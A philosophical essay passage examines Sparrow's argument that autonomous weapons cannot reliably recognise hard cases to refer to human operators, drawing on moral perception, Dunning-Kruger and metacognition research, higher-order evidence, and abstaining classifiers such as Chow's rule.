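A weapon may have to do several different things to refer a decision to a human, and Sparrow treats them together. In his manuscript, he mentions describing the ethical issues and recognising that a question is difficult. In the published article, he instead describes the weapon assessing its own ability to answer. His claim about complexity is much more convincing for some of these tasks than for others.

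Sparrow's objection is most convincing when applied to describing the issues. In Arkin's simulation, a drone found an enemy convoy with a taxi parked nearby. To describe this case well, the software would have to tell the operator that there may be civilians in the taxi, that the convoy is of fairly low importance, and that the drone will probably get another chance further down the road. Leaving out any of these facts could lead the operator to the wrong decision, and knowing that they matter is a large part of knowing how to decide. But a weapon can refer a case without describing it, by sending the pictures and letting the operator work out what is at stake. This takes more bandwidth and more of the operator's time.

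Recognising that a question is difficult is often easier than answering it. A new recruit who sees an enemy fighter sheltering behind a child may not know what the law permits, but he knows he should call his lieutenant. A defender of Sparrow could fairly reply that the recruit has had twenty years of moral education, and that he hesitates because he understands what a child's life is worth. The example shows that recognising a hard question can take less deliberation than answering it, but it doesn't show that a machine could recognise one without the recruit's understanding.

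The reply is stronger in cases that look difficult only when they are described correctly. The governor blocked an attack on a funeral because the map marked a cemetery. If the mourners had gathered in an unmarked field, and the software had classified them as a group of fighters, nothing about the case would have seemed difficult. To notice the problem, the machine would have had to recognise a funeral and understand why it matters, and it would need more or less the same abilities to decide the case well.

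Assessing its own ability is different again, because the cases a machine gets wrong may not be the ones people find hard. A person can easily tell a folded umbrella from a rifle, and doing so involves no moral question, yet a machine may often get it wrong. A trigger has to pick out the cases in which this particular machine is likely to err, and the evidence for that need not be ethical. Suppose testers find the machine wrong in four out of ten cases that involve someone lying on the ground. The weapon could then refer every such case, even if it cannot identify why it does badly on them. It could also refer when the image is blurred, its sensors disagree, or the scene is unlike anything in its training data. These signs are crude, and they miss errors made when the image is sharp and the scene is familiar. But using them takes no ethical deliberation, so the second premise is false for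 triggers of this kind.

Sparrow's argument about Adam may even help the designer here. If a dilemma belongs to a particular person, that is a reason to refer it to a person, but it does not show that only a person can detect it. A hospital's records system could reliably flag that an unconscious patient has left no instructions and that a relative must decide, even if the system were unfit to make the decision itself.

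A strict version of the second premise is true. Suppose that every decision is whether to attack or hold fire, and that one of the two is right. If a machine could identify exactly its wrong answers, it could reverse them and never make a mistake. Identifying its own errors perfectly is therefore at least as hard as judging perfectly. This no longer holds if the machine flags a mixture of right and wrong answers. If it flags a hundred cases and would have been wrong in fifteen of them, reversing all hundred answers would produce eighty-five mistakes. The machine still cannot solve those cases, but it has done all that a trigger has to do, which is to find cases where a human's attention is more useful than usual.

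### From equal complexity to equal unreliability

Even if noticing a hard case is as complex as deciding it, Sparrow still needs the premise that a machine does equally badly at equally complex tasks, which is false in general. French and Portuguese are about equally complex, yet many people speak one well and can barely speak the other. Performance also depends on practice, the available information, and which mistakes matter.

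Training a machine to notice hard cases may be easier in practice than training it to decide them. Training it to decide them requires the right answers, and people dispute what those are for the hardest cases. To train it to notice them, the trainers could show each case to ten officers. If five would attack and five would not, the trainers can label the case hard without knowing who is right. This method would miss cases where all ten officers agree but are mistaken.

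A more important difference is in which mistakes do serious harm. When a weapon decides whether to attack the soldier lying still, it can kill a wounded man or spare an ambusher who then kills others. When it decides whether to refer the case to a human, an unnecessary referral only takes some of the operator's time and perhaps loses the chance to attack. Designers can therefore bias the weapon heavily towards referring, but no bias in the decision to attack would be as safe in every situation.

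In the halting problem, the task is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, and any checker that always gives an answer will sometimes be wrong. But a checker that runs each program for a million steps, answers "it stops" if it has stopped by then, and otherwise refers the case is never wrong. It refers many cases needlessly, including any program that would have stopped one step later, but it shows that a machine that can't solve a problem in general can still avoid wrong answers by referring the cases it can't settle. Its answers are certain because the program has already stopped. Weapons mostly lack that kind of proof, since no sensor reading proves, for example, that a man is waiting in ambush.

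So the third premise fails as a general rule. Sparrow could replace it with the more modest premise that when a machine gets a case wrong because it has misread the situation, the same misreading will often make the case look easy. This happened with the governor that was nearly certain about the motionless soldier. The new premise doesn't depend on the relative complexity of the two tasks, and engineers can count how often errors and missed cases share a cause.

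### A thousand encounters

The claim that we "cannot trust" a machine to know when to refer a decision to a human can be read strongly or weakly. On the strong reading, the machine cannot usefully detect hard cases at all, so referring the cases it doubts would be no better than referring cases at random. On the weak reading, it can detect many hard cases, but not enough to justify letting it kill people in the cases it decides itself.

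The number of hard cases a weapon fails to refer means little unless one also knows how many cases it refers in total, because a weapon that refers every case misses none. Suppose a weapon has 1,000 encounters, of which 50 are hard. Without referrals, it would decide all 950 easy cases correctly and get 20 of the hard ones wrong. A referral trigger that catches 40 of the 50 hard cases and needlessly refers 95 easy ones would send the operator 135 cases. The weapon would decide the other 865 itself, including the 10 hard cases that the trigger missed.

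If the trigger's misses are unrelated to the machine's errors, the machine will get about 4 of those 10 cases wrong, because it errs 20 times in 50 in hard cases generally. But if the trigger misses exactly the cases that the machine gets wrong, all 10 decisions will be wrong.

| Trigger | Cases referred | Hard cases missed | Machine's wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Refers one case in ten at random | about 100 | about 45 | about 18 |
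| Catches 40 hard cases, misses unrelated to errors | 135 | 10 | about 4 |
| Catches 40 hard cases, misses exactly what the machine gets wrong | 135 | 10 | 10 |
| Refers everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Sparrow worries that the trigger will miss the same cases that the machine gets wrong. In this example the trigger still halves the number of wrong decisions when that happens, but only because it catches so many hard cases. If it caught 30 of them, it would still be finding hard cases far more often than chance, yet the 20 it missed could be the same 20 that the machine gets wrong. The operator would then review cases that the machine would have decided correctly, and the trigger would prevent no wrong decisions.

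The figures are invented, but they illustrate what a tester would have to measure. A manufacturer could truthfully report that its trigger catches 80% of hard cases whether the weapon makes 4 wrong decisions or 10. To find out which, someone has to check the 865 cases that the weapon decided itself and count the mistakes. This takes a lot of work, because nearly all of those decisions are right and because someone has to establish the right answer in hard cases that the weapon didn't mark as hard.

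The pattern also determines how much a more cautious setting would help. If the machine registers at least slight uncertainty in most of the cases it gets wrong, designers can have it refer cases at lower levels of uncertainty and catch more errors with a moderate number of extra referrals. If its confidence is highest where it is wrong, the same change will first add hundreds of easy cases with slight uncertainty, and will catch the errors only when the weapon refers almost everything and is hardly autonomous.

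The strong reading is therefore a factual claim, and it would be false of any machine with figures like those in the third row of the table. The weak reading also requires a view about how many wrongful killings are too many. For attacks on noncombatants, Sparrow suggests that the right standard may be perfection, because soldiers can always avoid attacking them deliberately. Four wrong decisions in a thousand would fail that standard, at least if they were decisions to attack someone protected. Simpson and Müller, replying to Sparrow's earlier argument about who is responsible when a robot kills, argue that the tolerance for such malfunctions does not have to be zero. They rely on a view about when it is permissible to expose people to risk, which they describe as widely acceptable though not beyond dispute.

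The law counts an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that a significantly unreliable weapon may fit that description. That rule doesn't give a number either, so people still have to decide what error rate is acceptable. The weak reading is much harder to refute than the strong one, since a critic can accept every measurement of a trigger and still hold that it isn't good enough for killing.

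### Judging the machine from outside

Even if the objection is right, people can still know where a machine is unreliable, and Sparrow relies on such knowledge when he allows that autonomous weapons may be reliable in restricted domains such as anti-submarine warfare. His reasons, given in his paper on surrender, are that every ship has its own acoustic profile and that an anti-submarine weapon is very unlikely to meet anything civilian that it could mistake for an enemy submarine. In a 2016 interview with Ethics & International Affairs, he called the claim that machines will never be able to tell targets apart "too swift" for some kinds of combat. He reached these conclusions by considering the machine, its sensors and the surroundings, without needing any machine to assess itself.

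Designers can turn this kind of assessment into a trigger for referral. They choose one type of target and one type of area, test the weapon there on cases whose right answers they know, and count its mistakes. If it makes few enough, they define the limits of the tested conditions using things instruments can measure, such as position, depth or time of day. The weapon decides for itself inside those limits, and holds fire or refers the case outside them. The vehicle that stops at the edge of a marine preserve works this way.

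People can sometimes make the ethical judgements in advance as well. Sparrow imagines fighting confined to a marked-out "kill box", in the air or under water, or on land after civilians have had time to leave. If victory there would serve an important military purpose, people might be able to guarantee that destroying any military object in the box would be justified. That would settle proportionality and necessity before launch, but not whether an enemy has surrendered or can no longer fight, and Sparrow doubts that confining the weapon makes this easier to detect. He considers having forces carry a beacon to signal surrender, which he thinks is more practicable for ships and vehicles than for people. But a crew may be unable to fight before anyone can switch the beacon on.

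Restricting the domain could make an otherwise indefensible trigger acceptable, even if the trigger gets no better. The trigger in the example catches 80% of hard cases and needlessly refers 10% of easy ones. Suppose the machine still errs in 40% of hard cases. In a patch of ocean where only 5 encounters in 1,000 are hard, the trigger would miss about one, so the machine would make at most one wrong decision. In a city where 500 in 1,000 are hard, the trigger would miss 100, and the machine would make between 40 and 100 wrong decisions. The trigger would also send the operator 450 cases.

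An outside assessment depends on its tests, and the testers may not have foreseen a neutral ship crossing the area, or an enemy who learns which signals the weapon looks for and imitates a harmless vessel. The problem is worse when nobody can explain how the system reaches its answers, because its successes in the tests then give less reason to expect success elsewhere. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that an autonomous weapon with an opaque system for identifying targets could make mistaken attacks that nobody could have foreseen. If the weapon is out of communications range, nobody may be able to stop an attack once it has begun.

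A narrow task also doesn't guarantee that the people who set it have judged well. In the summer of 2026, a Russian drone guided by AI killed three Ukrainian civilians. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with Sparrow, gives his account of the case. The drone's designers had built it to home in on propane tanks, and its users launched it towards a particular petrol station. Sparrow doubts that it was fully autonomous, because people had chosen the kind of target and the place. Its task was almost purely perceptual, and it may have done it well. A trigger that checked only the machine's confidence that it had found a propane tank would have given no warning about the people nearby. Any moral judgement about them had to come from whoever chose the station.

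Governments are trying to make assessment from outside more systematic. In an August 2026 opinion article for the Washington Examiner, *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, Charles Camosy describes a programme to rate autonomous systems for their readiness for particular military uses. He expects the programme to produce scores for how likely a target is to be a civilian, and for whether a given amount of force is "worth it" when civilians will die. He objects that just war theory requires a human to make such judgements. His objection is strong if a score determines whether a particular attack goes ahead, but weaker if commanders use the score to learn where the machine makes mistakes, because a commander who keeps a weapon out of a city because of its test results is making his own judgement.

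### Replies to Sparrow

Few writers have directly answered the objection to referral, partly because Sparrow's main conclusion in *Robots and respect* is that sending a machine to kill people expresses disrespect for their humanity. Most of his critics have replied to that conclusion.

In *A Response to Robert Sparrow*, published in the same journal later in 2016, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that autonomous weapons differ no more from accepted weapons in the respect they convey than accepted weapons differ from one another. They add that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, and sending autonomous weapons instead would kill fewer civilians, then sending the weapons is compatible with respect. Whether those weapons could tell when to ask for help is a separate question, though it affects how many civilians they would kill. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics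 of Autonomous Weapons* also discusses the relationship between the person who kills and the person who dies. In 2025 Heller and his critics debated, among other things, whether autonomous weapons are evil in themselves, as *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) illustrates. Sparrow has since written *Robots and Respect Revisited*, which according to its subtitle moves from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations.

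The closest thing to a reply is Gogoshin's *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (2023), which concerns the first premise. She accepts Sparrow's view that ethics is too complex for anyone simply to assume that moral machines are possible, but she challenges some of his premises, argues that his thought experiments can prompt other intuitions, and defends cautious optimism. If she is right, machines may eventually need to refer fewer decisions to humans, but this does not show that today's machines can tell when to refer.

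Sparrow returns to the question briefly in a 2021 paper. He notes that some authors expect people to step in when an AI system alerts them to an ethically fraught matter, while others, for whom he cites Miles Brundage (2014), think that nobody can program a machine to recognise such matters. He says that his conclusions bear on this worry too, but he argues mainly about whether machines can be ethical and does not further defend the claim that noticing is as complex as deciding. Graff comes closer to addressing that claim by treating moral sensitivity as a skill that plausibly underlies reliably doing the right thing. If it is a separate skill, someone could have it and still judge badly, or could judge well once prompted but fail to notice that there was anything to judge. Psychologists have looked for both kinds of people.

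## Is noticing a hard moral case as difficult as deciding it?

A student two weeks into a calculus course can often tell that an equation is beyond her because none of the methods she knows fits it, even if she has no idea of the solution. A nurse who finds a mole with a ragged edge and several colours sends the patient to a dermatologist without knowing whether the mole is cancerous. If people can also recognise hard moral questions that they can't answer, Sparrow is wrong to hold that seeing an ethical question as difficult takes deliberation as complex as answering it.

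The nurse knows a short list of warning signs, such as an uneven border or a recent change in size, which specialists drew up after studying many cancers. She needs little of the expertise that went into choosing the signs to apply them. But some melanomas have no pigment and look like harmless pink bumps, so a nurse who relies on the list may send such a patient home. Similarly, if an equation resembles last week's homework but contains a term that makes last week's method invalid, the student will probably solve it quickly and get it wrong.

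People can easily tell that a problem is difficult when its surface features show it. But moral difficulty is often apparent only to someone who already sees the situation correctly.

### Moral perception

Philosophers use the term *moral perception* for noticing the morally important features of a situation, which happens before anyone deliberates about what to do. In *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1991), Lawrence Blum gives the example of John and Joan, who are sitting on a subway train while a woman stands nearby with two full shopping bags. Joan notices that the woman is uncomfortable, but John sees her as just another standing passenger. If Joan pointed out the discomfort, John might immediately agree that one of them should offer a seat. He can judge the question well, but it doesn't occur to him that there is one, so he wouldn't think to ask anyone for advice.

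Psychologists have found some evidence that noticing a moral problem and reasoning about it are separate abilities. In the 1980s, Muriel Bebeau, James Rest and colleagues had dental students listen to recorded conversations in which nobody pointed out the ethical problem, and scored how much of it the students picked up. These scores were only moderately related to scores on a standard test of moral reasoning. This suggests that some students reason well about a dilemma once someone points it out but would miss it on their own, and that others notice dilemmas but reason less well about them.

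That finding weakens Sparrow's objection less than it might seem to, because a machine could be like John, who finds it easier to decide hard moral cases than to notice them.

Two lookouts are watching the motionless soldier, who may be wounded or waiting in ambush. Maria notices that he hasn't moved for ten minutes, wonders whether he is hurt, and calls her officer. She doesn't know whether he is wounded, or how likely a wound must be before shooting is wrong. Like the nurse, she has recognised a question without answering it. Tom has spent the morning searching for ambushers. He also notices that the man hasn't moved, but takes this as a sign of good training. He has the same facts as Maria, but nothing about the scene troubles him.

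Maria does better because she considers the possibility of a wound. That is much easier than working out what to do about it, and an army could give a recruit or a machine a rule beforehand that stillness may mean injury. But people can write that rule only because armies have long known about wounded soldiers. Noticing an important feature that nobody anticipated seems to take a general grasp of what matters and why, so Sparrow's premise looks about right for those cases.

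### Unskilled and unaware

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) proposed a theory of human error that is close to Sparrow's premise. They argued that for many intellectual tasks, the knowledge needed to give a right answer is the same knowledge needed to recognise one. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar writes bad sentences and can't see what is wrong with them. Kruger and Dunning also cite earlier research in which physics novices judged the difficulty of problems less accurately than experts did, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the example of the calculus student.

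They ran four studies on Cornell students, one on humour, one on grammar and two on logic. In the humour study, 65 students rated thirty jokes, with professional comedians' ratings as the standard. After each test, the students estimated how they compared with their peers. Across the studies, those in the bottom quarter scored on average better than 12% of the group but thought they had scored better than 62%. On one logic test, they got 9.6 of 20 questions right on average and thought they had got 14.2.

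A follow-up to the grammar study some weeks later tested whether weak students could recognise good work. Students from the bottom and top quarters each marked five other students' papers. On average, the top students' marks correlated with the true scores at 0.66, compared with only 0.37 for the bottom students' marks. The bottom students did not lower their opinion of their own work after seeing the better papers.

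The last study used a puzzle invented by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and you must choose which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, since a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Many people choose the 7 instead, although nothing behind it could break the rule. Among 140 students, the bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 out of ten such problems but thought they had solved 5.5. Kruger and Dunning then gave half of all the students a short lesson in logic and had everyone mark their own answers as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, students who had taken the lesson marked an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for those who hadn't.

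A student who tossed a coin for each answer would have marked about five correctly. The untrained students did worse because they consistently followed a wrong method, which also made their answers look right. A governor that is nearly certain about the motionless soldier fails in the same way.

The lesson shows that learning to solve a problem is enough to let someone spot past mistakes, but not that it is necessary. The weak students might have lowered their estimates without learning any logic if someone had just told them that most people get these puzzles wrong.

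Kruger and Dunning also say that people misjudge their own ability only when skill depends on knowledge and they know just enough to produce an answer. Most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs, because they know too little even to suppose they could. A basketball coach may understand the game very well and still know that he can't dunk, because dunking takes more than knowledge. A machine that assigns every object to some category always produces an answer, so it has nothing like the experience of having no answer, which tells a person that they can't translate the proverb.

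### The statistical objections

The gap between the 12th and the 62nd percentile is weaker evidence than it looks, because a similar gap would appear even if weak students knew no less about their own performance than strong ones. The bottom quarter of any group averages roughly the 12th percentile by definition, and the top quarter roughly the 88th. Suppose no student in a class has any idea how she did, and all of them guess the 65th percentile because people generally rate themselves a little above average. The bottom quarter will then overestimate by about 53 points and the top quarter will underestimate by about 23, producing a graph much like Kruger and Dunning's.

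Regression to the mean adds to the effect. A test score reflects luck as well as skill, so the bottom quarter includes some students who had a bad day. If they estimate their performance from how they usually do, they seem to overrate themselves. Kruger and Dunning knew of this problem, but replied that regression could not explain why the bottom quarter's estimates were nearly four times as far off as the top quarter's, or why the logic lesson changed people's estimates. A general tendency to rate oneself above average can explain why the bottom quarter was further off than the top, but not why the lesson had an effect.

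Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tested for two patterns that these artefacts could not produce. If people of low ability judge themselves less accurately, their errors should be larger, and a graph of self-rated against measured intelligence should bend. They found neither pattern among 929 adults who rated their own intelligence and took a standard reasoning test. But Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, attributes the null result to how they converted the self-ratings. People had marked their intelligence on a scale from 1 to 25, which the researchers converted in equal steps to IQ scores from 40 to 160. Someone who marked 20 probably meant roughly the top fifth of the population, an IQ of about 112, but the conversion made it 135, or the top hundredth. This would exaggerate the errors of people who rated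 themselves highly and shrink those of many at the bottom. Hiller admits that he has not tested his reading of what people meant. Gignac (2024), in *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, still calls the effect's influence negligible.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated the grammar study and one of the logic studies with about 3,500 people each, and compared two mathematical models of how people estimate their scores. In both models, a person combines her earlier beliefs about her ability with her impression of each answer. Let *p* be the chance that she answers a question correctly, and ε the chance that she is mistaken about whether she did. The chance that she believes she was right is then

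(1 − ε)*p* + ε(1 − *p*).

With ε at 0.4, someone who gets 5 of 20 questions right will on average believe she got 9, and someone who gets 15 right will believe she got 11. These estimates bunch in the middle. A sensible person who also expects to do fairly well will move her estimate further towards that expectation. So in this model, low scorers can overestimate their results even though they are no worse than anyone else at spotting mistakes.

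The rival model lets ε fall as the score rises, as Kruger and Dunning's theory requires, and it fitted the data better in both studies. For logic, the best-fitting values of ε ran from 50%, the same as guessing, for someone with no right answers to 35% for someone with a perfect score. For grammar, they ran from 45% to 35%. On these figures, weak performers are only modestly worse at spotting their mistakes, and strong performers are not good at it either. Jansen and colleagues inferred these values from people's estimates of their total scores, not from their judgements of each answer.

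### Measuring insight apart from skill

A more direct method is to have people rate their confidence in every answer. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain how to separate several things these ratings reveal. *Bias* is a person's overall tendency to be confident, whether or not she is right. *Sensitivity*, also called discrimination of errors, is how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones.

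Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 puzzles, get 70 right, and feel sure of 60 of their answers. Anna is right on 55 of the 60 she feels sure of, and Ben on only 42 of his. Their skill and overall confidence are the same, but if each passed the 40 doubtful answers to an expert, Anna would have 5 mistakes among the answers she kept and Ben would have 18. Ben's doubts don't help him find his mistakes, because he is right 70% of the time whether or not he feels sure.

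Calibration is a different property. Someone is calibrated if the answers she gives at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If Ben got 70% of the puzzles right and put his confidence at 70% for every one, he would be perfectly calibrated, but his confidence ratings would give him no way to choose which puzzles to pass to someone else.

Skill does limit sensitivity. Fleming and Lau describe someone guessing between two options. Half of his answers are right by luck, so he has no way to tell which ones they are. To allow for this limit, Fleming and Lau compare two quantities. The first, *d′*, measures how well a person tells the options apart, as the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence for each. The second, *meta-d′*, is the *d′* that someone with perfect insight would need to produce that person's confidence ratings. The ratio *meta-d′*/*d′* is the person's *efficiency*.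 If it is 0.7, she has lost 30% of the evidence behind her decisions by the time she rates her confidence in them.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, used these measures to test Kruger and Dunning's theory. Each of 151 current or former university students solved visual puzzles by choosing between two possible missing pieces. The first 48 puzzles measured skill. On the next 90, people also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Because separate puzzles measured skill, bad luck on the main test could not also mark someone as unskilled. Less skilled people had lower sensitivity, so they were worse at telling which of their answers were wrong. But their efficiency was no lower. They had less evidence to go on, but they used it as well as skilled people did. They were also less confident on average, as they should have been. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that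 the familiar pattern of overestimation comes almost entirely from the test scores and reveals little about self-knowledge.

Jansen's and McIntosh's teams disagree about what causes overestimation, but they agree that people who are worse at a task are worse at picking out their own mistakes in it. That partly supports Sparrow, because a trigger depends on sensitivity, and using poor evidence efficiently does not save anyone the weapon has misidentified. But weak performers are also less confident, which counts against him. Someone who is guessing can't tell which of his answers are wrong, but he can recognise that he is unreliable at that kind of question and pass all such questions to someone else.

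Nearly all this research uses puzzles with agreed answers. *Contested science* applies the same measures to how people interpret evidence, which is closer to public disputes, and reports that people with more insight into their own interpretations are less likely to polarise. But the researchers could still say which interpretations were correct. They couldn't do that for many moral questions, and nobody can calculate sensitivity without right answers.

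### Doubting a judgement without repeating it

Philosophers have asked how someone should respond to evidence that her own thinking is unreliable, when she has to use that thinking to respond. David Christensen gives a standard example in *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). A medical resident diagnoses a patient and prescribes drugs. A nurse then tells her that she has been awake for 36 hours, and she knows how often people make mistakes in that state. Her lack of sleep is evidence about her reasoning rather than about the patient's disease, so philosophers call it higher-order evidence. She should become less confident in the diagnosis, and to do that she only has to count the hours, which is much easier than making a diagnosis.

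Christensen argues that the resident must, at least to some extent, put aside her original reasons. Otherwise she could argue that the symptoms plainly indicate malaria, that she concluded malaria, and that tiredness therefore did no harm this time. She would be relying on the reasoning in question to show that it was sound. However, if her diagnosis was faultless, putting her reasons aside leaves her less confident than the symptoms warrant. Some philosophers reject Christensen's view and hold that a resident who read the symptoms correctly may stay confident. But a resident who misread them could feel just as sure that this advice applied to her. An organisation that sets rules for all its tired doctors will do better to follow Christensen.

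In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), Roger White considers whether people should treat their own beliefs like the readings of an instrument. On one version of this idea, your confidence in a conclusion should equal the reliability you would have expected of yourself before looking at the evidence. If the resident's diagnoses are right 60% of the time after a sleepless night, she should be 60% confident in each one. One of several difficulties White discusses is that this rule ignores how strong the evidence is in the case at hand. The resident would have to be 60% sure that a patient had a rare fever, and also 60% sure that a leg was broken when the bone was sticking through the skin.

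She could avoid this absurdity by using separate success rates for fevers and for open fractures, but the result would then depend heavily on how she sorts the cases. A weapon could easily apply a separate success rate to people lying on the ground. But suppose its errors are concentrated among wounded men who look like ambushers. To apply a lower rate to them, it would have to recognise that they were wounded, and then it wouldn't need the rate. In this case, as Sparrow suspected, the weapon would have to rely on its unreliable judgement to detect that the judgement is unreliable.

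In *Second Guessing* (2009), Sherrilyn Roush proposes a rule for self-correction that starts from how confident the person actually is. Imagine a witness who is 95% sure that the man in a line-up is the robber. She learns that when witnesses are 95% sure in such conditions, they are right 70% of the time, so she should lower her confidence to 70%. In symbols, let *q* be the claim, *x* her present confidence, and *y* the objective probability that *q* is true when she has that confidence. Her corrected confidence should then be

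P(*q* | P(*q*) = *x* and PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*,

where P is her own probability and PR the objective one. The resident can now be surer of the fracture than of the fever, as long as her stronger feelings of certainty go with better results.

This correction improves calibration but doesn't identify mistakes. It lowers the confidence of every witness who was 95% sure to 70%, including those who identified the right man. A weapon that made the same correction might refer all the cases it had rated at 95%, but the correction would not help it identify which of them were hard.

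A person can discount her judgement without relying on that same judgement if the grounds for doubt come from somewhere else, such as a clock, a colleague, or a record of past results. She still has to trust herself to read the clock, but that would be a serious problem only if, after a sleepless night, she were as bad at reading clocks as she is at diagnosis.

A record of moral mistakes is much harder to compile than one of wrong diagnoses. Medics who reach the motionless soldier can establish whether he was wounded, but no examination can establish whether three civilian deaths were excessive, so whoever keeps the record has to rely on other people's moral judgement. Often nobody goes to look at the body, so armies may not learn even the facts. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), confidence can diverge from performance especially where independent feedback is weak, and long-range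 attacks provide very little feedback.

### Outward signs of a hard case

A designer without such a record can still have a machine look for signs that tend to accompany moral difficulty, as the nurse does with moles. One such sign is a conflict between rules. Suppose one rule tells a weapon to attack armed men near a convoy's route, and another forbids it to attack anyone who may be wounded. If both rules apply to the same man, software can detect the conflict without knowing which rule should prevail, but only if it recognises that he may be wounded. A fixed ranking of rules can also settle the conflict before a human is told about it. In Arkin's ethical governor, for example, a prohibition always overrides an order to attack.

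Disagreement among judges is another sign that a case is hard, but judges with the same blind spot will agree. A panel of eighteenth-century slave-owners, for example, might have agreed that there was nothing to discuss about slavery. Designers can also lose this sign by excluding a lone dissenter. Kruger and Dunning excluded one of their eight comedians because that comedian's ratings did not correlate with the others'. This is reasonable with jokes, but a team that excludes the one officer who objects to an attack may be ignoring the only person who saw what was wrong with it.

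The stakes of an attack are easy to estimate roughly, for instance by counting the people within range of a blast. They indicate how bad a mistake would be, but not how likely one is. Referring every high-stakes case to a human would mean referring every attack on a person, so designers could instead make the weapon tolerate less doubt before referring a case when the stakes are higher.

Unfamiliarity matters because people have had no chance to work out what to do in that kind of situation. A machine can measure how much a scene differs from those it learned from, but this measure will also flag unusual cases that are easy to decide, such as an enemy tank painted pink.

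The motionless soldier might instead be lying behind a wall above a road, with a rifle beside him and a convoy due. A shell fragment hit him an hour ago, and he is unconscious. Because he is an armed enemy, nothing the software detects triggers any rule except the one that permits the attack. Several programs all classify him as an ambusher, and the training data include hundreds of ambushers in the same position. Nobody else is within range. The torn wrapper of a field dressing lies by his hand. A soldier who had once bandaged a friend might see it and realise that the man had been trying to treat himself. The weapon classifies the wrapper as litter because nobody thought to put wrappers on the list of signs.

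## What can be proved about a learner that may answer "I don't know"

Nobody can list every sign of a hard case, so designers may prefer to have a machine learn from examples when to refer a decision to a human. Learning theorists prove how many examples a program needs before it answers well, and some study programs that may also answer "I don't know", which they call abstention. Their theorems are relevant to Sparrow's premise that recognising a hard question is as complex as answering it, because they give separate figures for how many examples each task needs.

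Suppose a drone guards a stretch of sea where every vessel of 60 metres or more is a warship and every shorter one is a fishing boat. The drone has to learn this boundary from vessels that people have already identified. It measures lengths up to 100 metres to the nearest centimetre, so there are 10,000 possible lengths. This is about the easiest task a weapon could have, since length alone is enough to tell the vessels apart and no case calls for moral judgement.

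### The price of a mistake

The basic rule for abstaining is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's best answer is wrong, given what its sensors show. Let *C* be the cost of a wrong answer and *R* the cost of a referral. Answering costs *pC* on average, while referring costs *R* for certain. The machine should therefore refer when *pC* > *R*, or

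*p* > *R*/*C*.

If a wrong attack is 1,000 times as bad as a referral, the machine should refer whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.1%, assuming the human always decides correctly. If the human gets a fraction *h* of the referred cases wrong, the expected loss from a referral rises from *R* to *R* + *hC*, where *C* is the loss from a wrong attack, and the threshold rises from *R*/*C* to *R*/*C* + *h*. If the human errs in 1% of referred cases, the machine should refer only when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1.1%.

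The two possible mistakes need not be equally bad. Suppose sinking a fishing boat is as bad as 1,000 referrals and letting a warship go is as bad as 10. By the same reasoning, the drone should attack if the chance that the vessel is a warship is above 99.9%, hold fire if it is below 10%, and refer everything in between. If letting a warship go were less bad than a referral, the drone should never refer, because holding fire would always be better than referring.

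The drone only has to know which side of the threshold the probability falls on, not its exact value, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. But even that is hard to know. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

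Testers can try to show from outside that the drone's error rate is low enough for it to act alone. If the drone erred once in 1,000 times, the chance of *n* right answers in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. So testers need about 3,000 trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, or about 4,700 if one error occurs. Showing that the drone does better than a coin toss takes only five right answers in a row, since 0.5⁵ is about 3%. Showing that a machine may act alone therefore takes about 600 times as much evidence as showing that it beats guessing. That supports Sparrow to some extent, although collecting the evidence takes patience and money rather than ethical deliberation.

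Chow's rule also concerns the chance of error in the case at hand, which an average can hide. Suppose the drone is wrong half the time about vessels between 59 and 61 metres long, but only one vessel in 2,000 is that length. Its overall error rate is then 0.025%, well under the limit, yet it should refer all of those vessels. To discover this, testers would need enough trials in that narrow range. For the soldier lying still, they would need thousands of men lying in the same way. They would also need people to agree on how many referrals are as bad as one wrongful death, a moral judgement that the rule takes as given.

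### Learners that must never be wrong

Theorists have also studied learners that are never allowed to err. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learner reliable if the program it produces is always correct when it answers "yes" or "no". A program that always answers "I don't know" is reliable but worthless, so they also require the learner to be useful: with probability at least 1 − δ, the program must abstain in at most a fraction ε of cases, for δ and ε chosen in advance.

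A learner can keep every candidate rule that fits the examples so far and answer only when all of them agree. Suppose a drone learns to tell fishing boats from warships by length, and the longest fishing boat among its examples is 58.2 metres and the shortest warship is 61.5. Every boundary that fits the examples lies between those lengths, so the drone can be certain about any vessel outside the gap, and it refers any vessel inside it to a human. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, proved that no learner guaranteed never to err can abstain less often. If two rules that fit the examples disagree about a vessel, either could be the true one, so any answer might be wrong.

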